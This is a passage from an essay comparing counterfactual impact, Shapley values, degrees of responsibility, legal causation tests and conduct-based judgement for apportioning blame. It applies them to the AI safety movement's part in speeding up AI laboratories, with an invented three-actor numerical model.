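The Shapley value has the other three, so it must sometimes increase an agent's blame when the agent improves the outcome. In an invented example, two offices produce 10 if both use a new computer system, 2 if both use the old one, and nothing if their systems differ. The second office uses the old system. If the first office uses the new one, the total is 0, which is 10 short of the best. Under the Shapley value, the first office's blame is 1 of the missing 10 and the second's is 9. If the first office switches to the old system, the total rises to 2, but its blame rises from 1 to 4. The switch improves the total given what the second office is doing, but it moves the first office away from the system both would need to use to produce 10.

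Triantafyllou and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation in which two programs steer one figure across a grid of hazards. The first program chooses the moves. The second can overrule it but incurs a penalty for doing so, and decides when to overrule based on an estimate of the first program's reliability. The second program's blame should be lowest when that estimate is correct. It was lowest there under the counterfactual measure, but not under the Shapley value.

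The counterfactual measure did badly in another test, with four agents who all made the wrong choice. When one correct choice would have been enough to fix the problem, the agents' separate impacts added up to more than the total loss. When at least two were needed, every agent's impact was zero. The Shapley value always assigned exactly the total loss. As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule called *average participation*. For each possible group of agents, it divides the improvement the group could have made equally among the members who ever make a difference, then averages over all groups. It never assigns more blame than there was loss, and it avoids the effect seen in the grid, but the more cooperation the task requires, the more of the loss it leaves unassigned.

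They also consider what to do when it is uncertain how the agents behaved. Calculating Shapley values from a best guess tended to blame agents too much. The alternative is to give each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence, following the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. This rule never blames anyone too much, but the total blame it assigns shrinks as uncertainty grows. Accounts of the 2010 Singularity Summit disagree about whether Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, so the rule would base Yudkowsky's share on the version in which he only ran the conference.

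When chance affects an outcome, another part of the responsibility belongs to nobody. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it has a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, so they crash. Had both braked, there would still have been a 12% chance of a crash, so the cars can be responsible for only 0.88 of it. To divide the 0.88 between them, Mu and Najib assume that any car outside a coalition does its best to avoid the crash. The risk is 60% if only the first car fails to brake and 20% if only the second does. Averaged over both orders of adding the cars to the coalition, the first car's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2), or 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first car's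 share is larger because braking was more likely to stop it.

A similar adjustment would help with the claim that the movement made a race between AI laboratories more likely. Some chance of a race would have remained even if every named person had tried to prevent one, and nobody is to blame for that chance.

### How people judge members of a team

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgements of responsibility follow Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k+1). In an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, four players each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Depending on the condition, the team won if one player got it exactly right, if all four were close enough, or if their errors added up to a small enough total. Participants then scored each player's responsibility. When a result was overdetermined, the scores fell as the number of changes needed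 to make a player decisive rose, and the formula predicted the scores better than a simple counterfactual test. But participants also blamed players more for being further off, even when this made no difference to the team's result.

Ro'i Zultan and the same two researchers found that participants' judgements followed the formula, rather than dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among everyone who failed. In their challenge, players C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. If A and two other players fail, equal sharing gives A the same blame whoever succeeded. The formula gives A more blame if C succeeded, because the team would then have won if A and D had also succeeded. It gives A less blame if B succeeded, because the team then didn't need A to succeed.

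When all four failed, participants departed from the formula, which gives everyone 1/3, and blamed C and D more than A and B. Either A, C and D or B, C and D could have saved the team, so C and D belong to both groups, while A and B each belong to only one. Baier and colleagues criticize the formula for ignoring this difference, and the participants' judgments support their criticism here.

Lagnado and colleagues then asked whether people also care about how important a player looked before the game. They recruited 40 people online to judge contestants in an imaginary game show, whose teams had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Participants first rated how critical player A was in teams of different sizes and structures. They gave high ratings when the team could not win without A, and lower ratings the more substitutes A had. A simple rule that gave an indispensable player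 the maximum score and divided that score equally among substitutes had a correlation of 0.97 with the ratings. The probability that A's performance would turn out to be decisive had a correlation of only 0.62.

The participants then saw results and rated how responsible A was for them. When the team's structure stayed the same, they held A more responsible when A had been decisive than when A had not, as the formula predicts. But when all four members failed, they blamed A more if everyone had been required to succeed than if one success would have been enough. The formula gives the opposite answer, because A's degree is 1/4 when everyone was required, since three others also had to change, and 1 when one success was enough, since A alone could have saved the team. Lagnado and colleagues conclude that people combine judgements of how critical the role was beforehand and how close the person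 came to making the difference.

Their study was small and used an invented game show in which nobody was harmed, so it is weak evidence of how much weight people give to each judgement in serious matters. It may still explain why arguments about the movement so often concern whether somebody's role was essential. Altman said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. People who accept this will probably hold him largely responsible, even if they think someone else would have persuaded the founders.

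### The courts

Judges faced these problems long before computer scientists did. The but-for test fails when there are several sufficient causes, as it does for the two careless campers. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed asking instead whether an act was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). An act passes this test if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the act. Each camper's fire passes because it was sufficient by itself. All three polluters pass too. For example, Firm 2's 30 units were not necessary to kill the fish, but they were a necessary part of the 80 units that firms 1 and 2 poured, which were enough to kill them.

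Beckers points out a difficulty with applying the NESS test link by link when causes work through several steps. Suppose one assassin holds his fire, which allows a second assassin's bullet to hit and kill the victim. The test then counts holding fire as a cause of death. Beckers therefore adds the counterfactual condition that there must be an alternative act that would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or any part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim by part of the same route, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause.

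The law also has a doctrine about whether later choices relieve an earlier contributor of responsibility. In a case discussed by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, A throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken near a forest. The fire is about to go out when B deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that only B caused the forest fire, whether or not A meant to start one. In Chockler and Halpern's framework, A is also a cause if B would not have acted without seeing the flames. An advocate who introduced founders to an investor resembles A, and whether the founders' later choices relieve the advocate of responsibility depends on which view one takes.

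Courts don't always divide damages among the people who jointly caused a harm. Under joint and several liability, a common rule in American law, the owner of a $100 bottle that Suzy and Billy broke together can collect the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. Suzy may then try to recover Billy's share from him. Friedenberg and Halpern conclude that legal penalties depend on more than degrees of blame, though they think blame is likely to matter when Suzy and Billy divide the cost between themselves.

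Judith Sindell, the plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), had developed a tumour that she attributed to DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had given her mother to prevent a miscarriage. Many companies had sold the same drug, and she couldn't tell which one had made her mother's pills, so she would have lost against any single company under the but-for test. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

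A company's market share is roughly the probability that her mother took its pills, so the ruling treats the companies much as Chockler and Halpern treat the ten marksmen. A company that sold a fifth of the DES would pay a fifth of the damages in every case, and over many cases it would pay for about as much harm as it had done. This works because there were many victims, the pills were interchangeable and sales records gave the probabilities. DeepMind was founded only once, and no similar records show how much influence each person who helped had.

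## Judging conduct and policy instead of marginal effects

Counterfactual impact, Shapley values and degrees of responsibility all measure each person's relation to an outcome. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Richard Ngo (2026) judges many of the movement's members and recruits without starting from an outcome. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he is writing largely about former colleagues, and he counts himself among those at fault. While preparing the essay, he reread an old post criticising the field's reluctance to challenge the AI companies and found that he had once given it the strongest downvote the website allowed. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

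### Pessimization

Ngo says the safety field planned to advance *alignment* (getting AI systems to do what people want) faster than *capabilities* (what the systems can do). He argues that people working under the name of alignment instead drove much of the progress in capabilities, including work that led to ChatGPT. He doesn't claim to know that this was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself or anyone else to add up consequences on that scale. He is confident of a narrower claim, that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls *pessimization*, can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

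He wants individuals, rather than a tribunal, to hold people accountable by demanding honest public conversations about what happened and letting the answers guide whom they work for, fund and associate with. He is therefore judging whether people can be trusted, and somebody who contributed to a disaster could be judged favourably if they then said candidly what had gone wrong.

Ngo criticizes the habit of justifying work by its marginal effects. Many things could happen without a given project, so a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which the project helps, and salary and prestige make that scenario attractive. His main example is the *overhang* argument. If chips pile up while algorithms lag, a breakthrough in algorithms could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capabilities, so it may be safer to improve algorithms now. Ngo says that people in AI safety made this argument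 about algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. If they had all succeeded, no such constraint would have remained. Altman also told him that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve the chip overhang. Ngo stopped believing him only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

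A defender of the argument replied in the comments that it concerns how fast AI passes through the dangerous stage, not when it gets there, and that this reasoning survives Ngo's criticism. It may, but Ngo's complaint is that the people who used the argument had good reasons to want it to be true and few colleagues willing to point this out. He proposes that the community treat appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker has shown integrity, for example by openly criticising an employer. A commenter he calls Lukas objected that this norm would demand too much conformity and rule out good strategies along with bad ones. It would also be hard on an unknown researcher with a sound argument and no record, but when nobody can check an argument, the record of the person making it is some of the only evidence available.

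The charge of pessimization also depends on a counterfactual. In the comments under his earlier post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), Ngo explained that pessimizing, like optimizing, refers to pressure in a direction and need not mean reaching the worst possible outcome. But one critic of the later essay argued that the natural test was whether people left things worse than if they had done nothing, and doubted that the safety community had made alignment worse at any given level of capability. Another commenter, Tom, expected that alignment would be further along at today's level of capability if everyone worried about safety had refused capabilities jobs. Both could be right, since the community may have left things better than if it had done nothing, but much worse than if it had taken an obvious alternative.

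### Choosing for more people than yourself

Ngo's main remedy is the principle that people should treat each choice as one they make for a considerably larger group. For example, someone who is considering joining a laboratory she distrusts, hoping to make it slightly less harmful, should ask what would happen if many people like her did the same. He gives six grounds for this principle, some stronger than others.

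One reason to judge conduct instead of marginal effects is that conduct sets norms for the field. This is plausible for conduct that others can see, but refusals are usually invisible. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group on complex systems in Prague, described a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published none of it and got no credit. For the next couple of years it had trouble keeping people and finding money. Kulveit added that Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for his integrity because he joined OpenAI and then left. If Kokotajlo had foreseen the problem and stayed away, he would have set no norm, because hardly anyone would have heard of him. Ngo answered that communities that learn to reward such refusals will do better in the long run. This in effect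 concedes that the norm has to exist before refusing can strengthen it.

Imitation is a stronger reason to judge conduct and policy. A commenter described how Redwood Research, a safety organisation, began working on containing untrustworthy AI systems for reasons specific to its own situation. Many junior researchers then copied the work without knowing those reasons and, in the commenter's view, largely wasted their time. But a proper calculation of counterfactual impact would already include the effects of being copied, so considering imitation corrects a common omission in marginal reasoning without replacing it.

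Ngo also thinks it is worse to underestimate your influence than to overestimate it, since in the first case your actions matter much more than you thought. Parfit's voter reasons similarly about a small chance of deciding an election. But this raises the stakes of acting and abstaining alike, so it doesn't favour either. The same is true of Ngo's suggestion that people who were right early about AGI are likely to be right about other things, so their work may matter more than other people's. The founders of OpenAI could have told themselves that. Ngo observes that many people in the field want to pull some lever that feels important, and both arguments encourage them to think they have found one.

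The fifth ground is that other people's decisions may be logically correlated with yours, as when two copies of the same program must give the same answer. One commenter thought Ngo overestimated how often human decisions are linked in this way. People differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethics and their guesses about others, so very few are close to being copies of one another. Ngo replied to another reader that by entanglement he meant something much broader than logical correlation, including norms and the boundaries of coalitions. The principle therefore does not depend on this ground.

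Kant's test is whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. The result depends on how one words the principle and what one expects to happen if everyone acts on it. Ngo uses the test to argue against joining AI laboratories. A commenter who supports joining them imagined that everyone concerned about extinction had stayed away for fifteen years. In the commenter's view, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on, somewhat more slowly, and nobody inside would have been warning politicians about the danger. Another reader noticed that the commenter had applied Ngo's own test and reached the opposite answer.

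Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise AI systems, offered a version that an employee can apply to a single project. Marks asks whether it would be good for every AI developer to have the result. If so, the work was probably not just a way to get Anthropic ahead. Marks admitted to having recently published less, which might be a bad sign.

### "Someone else would have done it"

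Ngo uses Altman's 2015 email to Musk as a central example of what he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people regard an outcome as so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become one of its main causes.

Three laboratories that launch similar products in the same month can each truthfully offer the excuse that the other two would have started a race anyway, much like the ten people who each released GPT-2. But it does not follow that the race would have happened without any of them. Each excuse takes the other two laboratories' behaviour as given, and that behaviour is part of what is in dispute.

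The excuse also works when only one laboratory acts. If A releases, so that B and C no longer need to, A can still say truthfully that one of them would have done it. But this is true because B and C were willing to release, and they may have been telling themselves the same thing about A.

Whether "someone else would have done it" excuses a group depends on who the someone else is. If a fourth company that cared nothing for safety would have released the same product a year later, the three laboratories together brought the race forward by a year and are jointly responsible for that year. If the only substitutes were one another, they are jointly responsible for the whole race. Parfit's approach of identifying the smallest group that could have prevented a harm separates these cases in the same way. Ngo claims that the main potential substitutes for the researchers behind ChatGPT were others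 who also said they were motivated by alignment and justified their work the same way. If he is right, the excuse was true for each researcher but does not excuse them as a group.

The same question applies to DeepMind's first investment. Yudkowsky could say that Hassabis might have approached Thiel at the Summit without an introduction, and the Summit's organisers could say that Yudkowsky might have introduced them elsewhere. Both may be right, but the movement as a whole can claim that its help made no difference only if Hassabis would have found a backer outside its circle.

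Ngo compares this kind of marginal reasoning to an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell before it bursts. The problem in both cases is that your decisions and other people's influence each other, and while you wait for the right moment you make the bubble bigger.

A sharper complaint in the comments was that people who speed up AI for the sake of safety commit "a kind of accounting fraud" by counting their good effects as counterfactual and their bad ones as inevitable. Treating the two differently can be legitimate, because companies earn money from capable systems whoever works for them, while research with no commercial use may depend on a few worried people. But the commenter Raemon pointed out that companies are also motivated to fix visible problems that stop them selling a product. On this argument, safety researchers who say that capabilities would have come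 anyway should say the same of much of the safety work that made those capabilities saleable, and claim less credit for it.

### Tallinn and the investment in Anthropic

In an online discussion in 2025, Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, answered people who asked why someone so worried about AI would invest in it. He denied that AI would have come much more slowly without his money. He wrote that prominent founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. But he called the criticism fair under functional decision theory, in which an agent should choose the policy that is best when everyone who reasons the same way follows it. Under the more familiar causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, taking everyone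 else's choices as given.

Tallinn may have conceded too much. The substitutes he named were ordinary venture capitalists, who do not reason as he does and would presumably still have invested if every safety-minded donor had refused. If his prediction is correct, the theory gives little reason to object to the investment itself.

Venture capitalists could not have replaced the approval of a well-known advocate of AI safety. Tallinn accepted that signalling approval was a real concern and said it had made him hesitate. He had discussed it at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought it plausible that having investors known for caring about safety had helped Anthropic recruit at the start, though he wasn't sure. It was not obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

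His stated policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He was open to improving it, but any better policy would have to take into account that his giving rises and falls with his wealth, and that it is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares do well. That is a good argument for a donor to hold such shares, but a weaker one for being among the first to back a new laboratory, since buying shares in existing companies could give a donor much of the same protection.

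Wei Dai, whose work helped inspire functional decision theory, had declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, and Tallinn cited this in support of the criticism. Dai then explained that the theory had played no part in the decision. Dai suspected that the theory, worked out properly, would link a typical person's choice to hardly anyone else's, perhaps only to those of near-copies of that person in other possible universes. Dai had declined to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans, taking part in something Dai thought increased the risk of extinction, and becoming biased in the company's favour. These are all familiar moral reasons, and none depends on whether the money would have made a difference.

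### Whether a policy was a good one

Ngo's approach still requires judging consequences, as Marks's response to the essay showed. The part that might change Marks's own career was the argument that Marks follows roughly the same policy as the earlier safety researchers whom Ngo criticises, that those researchers made things worse, and that Marks should therefore stop. Marks accepted the first premise and was willing to stop if the second was true, so the argument depended on whether the earlier work had made things worse. Ngo answered that settling this would require counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate, and that he cared more about how far people had been rationalising. But rationalising is a worse fault if it led to a disaster than if it led people to do something useful for bad reasons.

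Ngo's preferred alternative, deep scientific work on how agents and minds operate, raises the same problem. A commenter on the earlier post objected that if such work is as powerful as Ngo hopes, it will speed up capabilities too. Ngo called this a deep gap in his case that he would have to bridge.

The early advocates are often being judged just for giving public warnings. One reader suggested that drawing attention to the importance of AGI was bound to lead some people to race towards it, and that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially at first. On that view, a movement could have behaved well throughout and still contributed far more to capabilities than to safety, because no available plan would have given a much better ratio. Another reader asked how far one should go to avoid hastening the inevitable, and whether that meant refusing to talk publicly about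 superintelligence. Few of Ngo's supporters would accept that policy, though it would have prevented much of what critics blame on the movement.

People can also adapt rules to suit themselves. Someone who wants to work at a laboratory can interpret integrity in a way that allows it, just as a consequentialist can choose a forecast that justifies it. The best reply in that discussion was that a community's rules are at least harder to change later. People can revise a forecast every month, and others cannot easily tell whether new evidence or a job offer caused the change.

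### Reading motives from results

Ngo's case depends on claims about why people acted as they did, and he got at least one of these wrong. His essay contrasted outsiders who had kept dangerous ideas to themselves with Dario Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. That paper showed how predictably language models improve with size. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one said a well-placed source had told them that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the work, and he withdrew the claim. Treating publication as evidence of a motive is an easy mistake to make about anyone whose projects turned out to be influential.

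Other explanations fit the same conduct. A commenter argued that people who expect AI systems to do most of the alignment work later will think advancing capabilities is less harmful, and need not be deceiving themselves. Some careers also don't look like a pursuit of prestige. Paul Christiano, the researcher whose arguments Ngo examines most closely, and Jacob Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment work. Ngo thought this was consistent with his account, because a few years at a leading laboratory give a person most of the money and status available there. An account that explains both staying and leaving is hard to test. One reader also told Ngo that he gains from his own position, since his criticisms have brought him considerable attention and respect.

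### What they could have known

The essay's argument is strongest where people had been warned and did not respond. By that standard, the 2010 introduction is hard to condemn, because it came years before anyone was competing to build large language models.

OpenAI's founders had more warning. A commenter on *What just happened?* who had looked through the trial documents identified Hassabis as the unnamed correspondent who sent Musk the Slate Star Codex essay in January 2016. If so, the warning came from a competitor with an interest in discouraging a new laboratory. That gave Musk a reason to doubt the sender's motives, but it did not weaken the essay's argument.

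Ngo has moved in both directions on whether the problem was foreseeable. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he told an earlier critic, "you were significantly closer to the correct position than I was", so at least one person had seen part of the problem at the time. But he thought they had both missed the more important question of whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research. When a reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised a paper by OpenAI researchers on training language models with human ratings, Ngo called this surprising and useful, and moved somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. Another reader added that Yudkowsky was mainly pleased that the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when pushed too far.

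People may also know what should happen without being able to bring it about. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* (2026), a reply to Ngo's earlier post, lists the internal struggles at OpenAI, from Musk's departure to the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. It counts only two victories for the safety side, Musk's departure and the campaign that stopped the company from becoming fully for-profit, and the second needed pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. If safety-minded staff were too few to win, those who criticised their employers in public might have lost their jobs without changing the companies. Ngo could reply that public criticism would still have warned people deciding whether to join, some of whom were joining because colleagues they trusted were already there.

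People who could not see ahead can still be judged on two further questions. The first is how much harm their plan would do if it were mistaken. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute once hoped to build a superintelligence itself, but Ngo defends it on this ground because its plan began with years of theory and would probably have failed harmlessly at that stage. Dai replied that, according to someone who worked there, the institute was still recruiting for a serious push towards AGI around 2016. The second question is whether people say in advance which beliefs their decisions rest on, and admit it when those beliefs prove false. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for publishing a defence of his past work, though he finds it more defensive than neutral. He says that Yudkowsky and almost all the others with the most influence over the field have written nothing similar.

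## A worked case in which the methods disagree

Two people can agree on everything the movement did and everything that would have happened without it, yet disagree about whether its record is good or bad. A model with three actors is enough to show this. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of what happened.

The actors are M, the movement; B, the commercial AI developers; and R, the researchers, companies and officials who were receptive to arguments about safety. Suppose universities and governments would produce frontier AI on some date even if all three stayed out. Either M or B alone would bring that date forward by four years. Together they would bring it forward by only five, because much of their work overlaps. R has no effect on the date.

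M and R produce safety gains only together, because nobody raises the subject without M or acts on it without R. To compare these gains with acceleration, we assume they are worth as much as three extra years before frontier AI arrives. B has no effect on the gains.

| Who takes part | Acceleration (years) | Safety gains (years of delay) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 4 | 0 | −4 |
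| B | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M and B | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| M and R | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| B and R | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| M, B and R | 5 | 3 | −2 |

The bottom row represents the actual world, in which AI came five years early. The safety gains make up for three of those years, so the world is two years worse off than if nobody had taken part.

Calculating M's share of each column and then subtracting relies on the additivity axiom. Ferey and Dehez give a parallel legal example. A and B poison one fish farm, B and C poison another, and B owes the same total whether the court settles the two harms together or separately.

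### The movement's result under each method

M's counterfactual impact is the actual outcome minus the outcome if B and R had acted without M. B and R would have brought AI forward by four years and produced no safety gains. M therefore adds 5 − 4 = 1 year of acceleration and 3 − 0 = 3 years' worth of safety gains, so its impact is 3 − 1 = **+2**. The net column gives the same answer, since −2 − (−4) = +2.

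The Shapley value averages what M adds when it joins before its partner and when it joins after. M adds four years of acceleration if it comes before B and one if it comes after, so its share of the acceleration is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. It adds no safety gains if it comes before R and three years' worth if it comes after, so its share of the safety gains is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5. M's Shapley value is therefore 1.5 − 2.5 = **−1**.

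Going through all six orders confirms this. M adds −4 in the two orders where it joins first, −1 in the two where it joins second and +2 in the two where it joins last. The six contributions add up to −6, so their average is −1.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility applies to statements that are either true or false, such as "the bottle broke", but acceleration is an amount, so applying the measure here needs an extra assumption. One can split the amount into separate statements ("AI came at least one year early", "at least two years early", and so on), find M's degree for each and add them up, though Chockler and Halpern do not propose this.

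As with the two calls to the fire brigade, M alone or B alone would have been enough for each of the first four years, so each of those years counts as ½ for M. The fifth year needed both of them and counts as 1. M's total for acceleration is 4 × ½ + 1 = 3. Every year's worth of safety gains needed both M and R, so M's total for safety is also 3, and its net result is 3 − 3 = **0**.

The movement's record is therefore good, bad or neutral, depending on the method. All three calculations start from the same few facts, such as that M adds four years of acceleration without B and one year with B, but they differ in which of those facts they use. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* notes that the lawyers' NESS test requires only one scenario in which an injurer's contribution is the whole injury. M passes this test for all five years of acceleration and for all the safety gains.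 If each year counted in full, M's result would be 3 − 5 = −2.

Judging conduct gives no number here, because the table contains nothing about what the movement's members knew or what they told other people.

### Adding up the three actors

M and R would still have brought AI forward by four years without B, so B's counterfactual impact is −1. There would have been no safety gains without R, so R's counterfactual impact is +3.

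| Method | M | B | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | +2 | −1 | +3 | +4 |
| Shapley value | −1 | −2.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Degree of responsibility, year by year | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the true total of −2. The counterfactual impacts add up to +4 because they credit the same safety gains of 3 in full to both M and R, making 6, and omit four of the five years of acceleration, for which neither M nor B was necessary. The fifth year is counted twice, once for M and once for B, so the sum is 6 − 2 = 4. The degrees of responsibility count six years on each side and sum to zero.

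If all three actors published honest reports of their counterfactual impact, a reader who added them up would think the overall outcome was good. As with Victoria's donation, the mistake is adding the impacts, and M's +2 still correctly measures what M alone changed. The impact of removing M together with another actor depends on which actor it is. M and R together have an impact of −2 − (−4) = +2, while M and B together have an impact of −2 − 0 = −2.

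The example also supports Baier and colleagues' warning against comparing Shapley shares across situations. M has a half share of both the acceleration and the safety gains, but the two don't cancel out, because half of five years is more than half of three.

### The mirror case

Now suppose the two sides change places. M and B bring AI forward by three years if both take part, and not at all otherwise. Safety gains are worth four years if only one of M and R takes part, and five if both do. Perhaps receptive officials would have taken up the subject even if the early advocates had never written about it. The actual world is 5 − 3 = 2 years better off than if nobody had taken part.

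Without M there would have been no acceleration, and R would still have produced four years' worth of safety gains. M therefore adds one year's worth of safety gains and three years of acceleration, so its counterfactual impact is 1 − 3 = **−2**.

M's Shapley share of the safety gains is ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, and its share of the acceleration is ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, for a net value of 2.5 − 1.5 = **+1**.

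Counted year by year, M's degree of responsibility is ½ for each of the first four years' worth of safety gains and 1 for the fifth, for a total of 3. It is 1 for each of the three years of acceleration, which also totals 3, so the net result is again **0**.

| Method | M | B | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | −2 | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| Shapley value | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +2 |
| Degree of responsibility, year by year | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |

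Neither method consistently favors the movement. A defender who prefers counterfactual impact because it gives +2 in the original case would have to accept −2 here, and a critic who prefers the Shapley value would have to accept +1. The counterfactual impacts again have a total with the wrong sign, −4 in a world that is better off by 2, because the same three years of acceleration are included in the impacts of both M and B, while most of the safety gains are included in no one's.

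### Why the verdicts part

We can sort each year on either side by what M and its partner (B for acceleration, R for safety) would each have achieved alone. If adding a participant never reduces the effect, there are only four possibilities. The table gives M's credit or blame for a year of each kind.

| What the year required | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
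| M, with or without the partner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The partner, with or without M | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either of them (overdetermined) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both of them (jointly necessary) | 1 | ½ | 1 |

The methods agree about any year that only one of the two could have produced. They disagree about overdetermined years, which counterfactual impact credits to neither partner, and about years that required both, which it credits in full to each.

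In the original case, M shares in four overdetermined years of acceleration, one jointly necessary year of acceleration and three jointly necessary years' worth of safety gains. Counterfactual impact excludes the four overdetermined years, leaving three years' worth of safety gains against one year of acceleration. The Shapley value gives M half of everything, or 1.5 years' worth of safety gains against 2.5 years of acceleration.

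In general, the two methods give different verdicts when either the benefit or the harm is overdetermined and the other is jointly necessary. Moving from counterfactual impact to the Shapley value raises the weight of each overdetermined year from 0 to ½ and lowers the weight of each jointly necessary year from 1 to ½, so the verdict shifts towards the overdetermined side. In the original case the harm was overdetermined, and the verdict fell from +2 to −1. In the mirror case the benefit was overdetermined, and the verdict rose from −2 to +1.

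The move can change a verdict without reversing it, because a reversal requires a shift larger than the counterfactual impact itself. Suppose the safety gains in the original case are worth g years instead of three, and still need both M and R. M's counterfactual impact is then g − 1, its Shapley value is g/2 − 2.5 and its result by degrees of responsibility is g − 3. Counterfactual impact is positive when g is above 1, the responsibility result when g is above 3, and the Shapley value when g is above 5. Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value therefore give opposite verdicts for any g between 1 and 5, not only for the original three.

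The disagreement disappears if the safety gains and the acceleration are overdetermined to a similar extent. For example, if the original figures for acceleration still hold, but M alone, R alone or both together would produce safety gains worth three years, all three methods give M a negative result. Its counterfactual impact is 0 − 1 = −1, its Shapley value is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and its result by degrees of responsibility is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5.

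It also doesn't arise for people who think the movement's effects were all good or all bad. Someone who welcomes earlier AI, as Altman does, counts acceleration as a benefit. If each year early is worth as much to him as a year's worth of safety gains, the original case gives M 3 + 1 = 4 by counterfactual impact, 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 by the Shapley value and 3 + 3 = 6 by degrees of responsibility. He has little reason to care which method people use, whereas Yudkowsky has good reason to care.

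The result of 0 by degrees of responsibility depends partly on the numbers chosen. If the safety gains were worth four years, it would be +1. M has only one partner on each side, so the objection that the degree ignores how many groups an actor belongs to, which *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) also raises, does not apply here. The degree differs from the Shapley value only on the jointly necessary years, for which it assigns full responsibility to each partner instead of splitting it.

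### Redescribing the outcome

The year-by-year method involves a choice that is easy to miss until one describes the acceleration in a single statement. In the original case frontier AI arrived five years early, so "at least four years early" and "five years early" are both true descriptions.

If the outcome is "at least four years early", either M or B alone would have been enough to bring it about. The outcome depends on M only after one other change, removing B, so k = 1 and M's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = ½. If the outcome is "five years early", it depends on M with no other change, because AI would have come only four years early without M. So k = 0 and M's degree is 1. M's degree doubles even though only the description of the outcome has changed.

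The choice can change whether M's overall result is positive or negative. Multiplying all five years by M's degree for "at least four years early", which is ½, makes M's part of the acceleration 2.5 and its result 3 − 2.5 = +0.5. Using the degree for "five years early", which is 1, makes M's part 5 and its result 3 − 5 = −2. The year-by-year method gives a figure between these because it uses ½ for some years and 1 for others.

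Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that verdicts about causes depend on the model. One of his examples is a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. In one model, either is enough to start the fire, and the match's degree of responsibility is ½. In another, the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, and the match's degree of responsibility is 1. Halpern says there is not necessarily a right model, but he sees this as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better, which he says lawyers argue about all the time.

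His defence works well for the forest, since somebody can find out whether the wood was wet, but less well for the arrival of AI. Both descriptions of AI's arrival are true and follow from the same table, so no further fact could show that one is the better model. The choice depends on what the person asking cares about. If losing four years of warning was already enough to leave the world unprepared, "at least four years early" is the natural description, and the movement can point out that the commercial developers would have brought AI that early anyway. It can't use that argument if the fifth year was the one that mattered.

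Chockler and Halpern also suggest an engineering use for the degree of responsibility. A system can't do without a component whose degree is 1, so engineers who want a reliable system try to keep every component's degree low. On this reading, M's degree of ½ means that the first four years of acceleration had a backup, and its degree of 1 means that the fifth had none.

### Before anyone knew what B would do

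The calculations so far assume that B participates. But the movement began arguing its case around 2000, when few people could have known whether commercial developers would join in.

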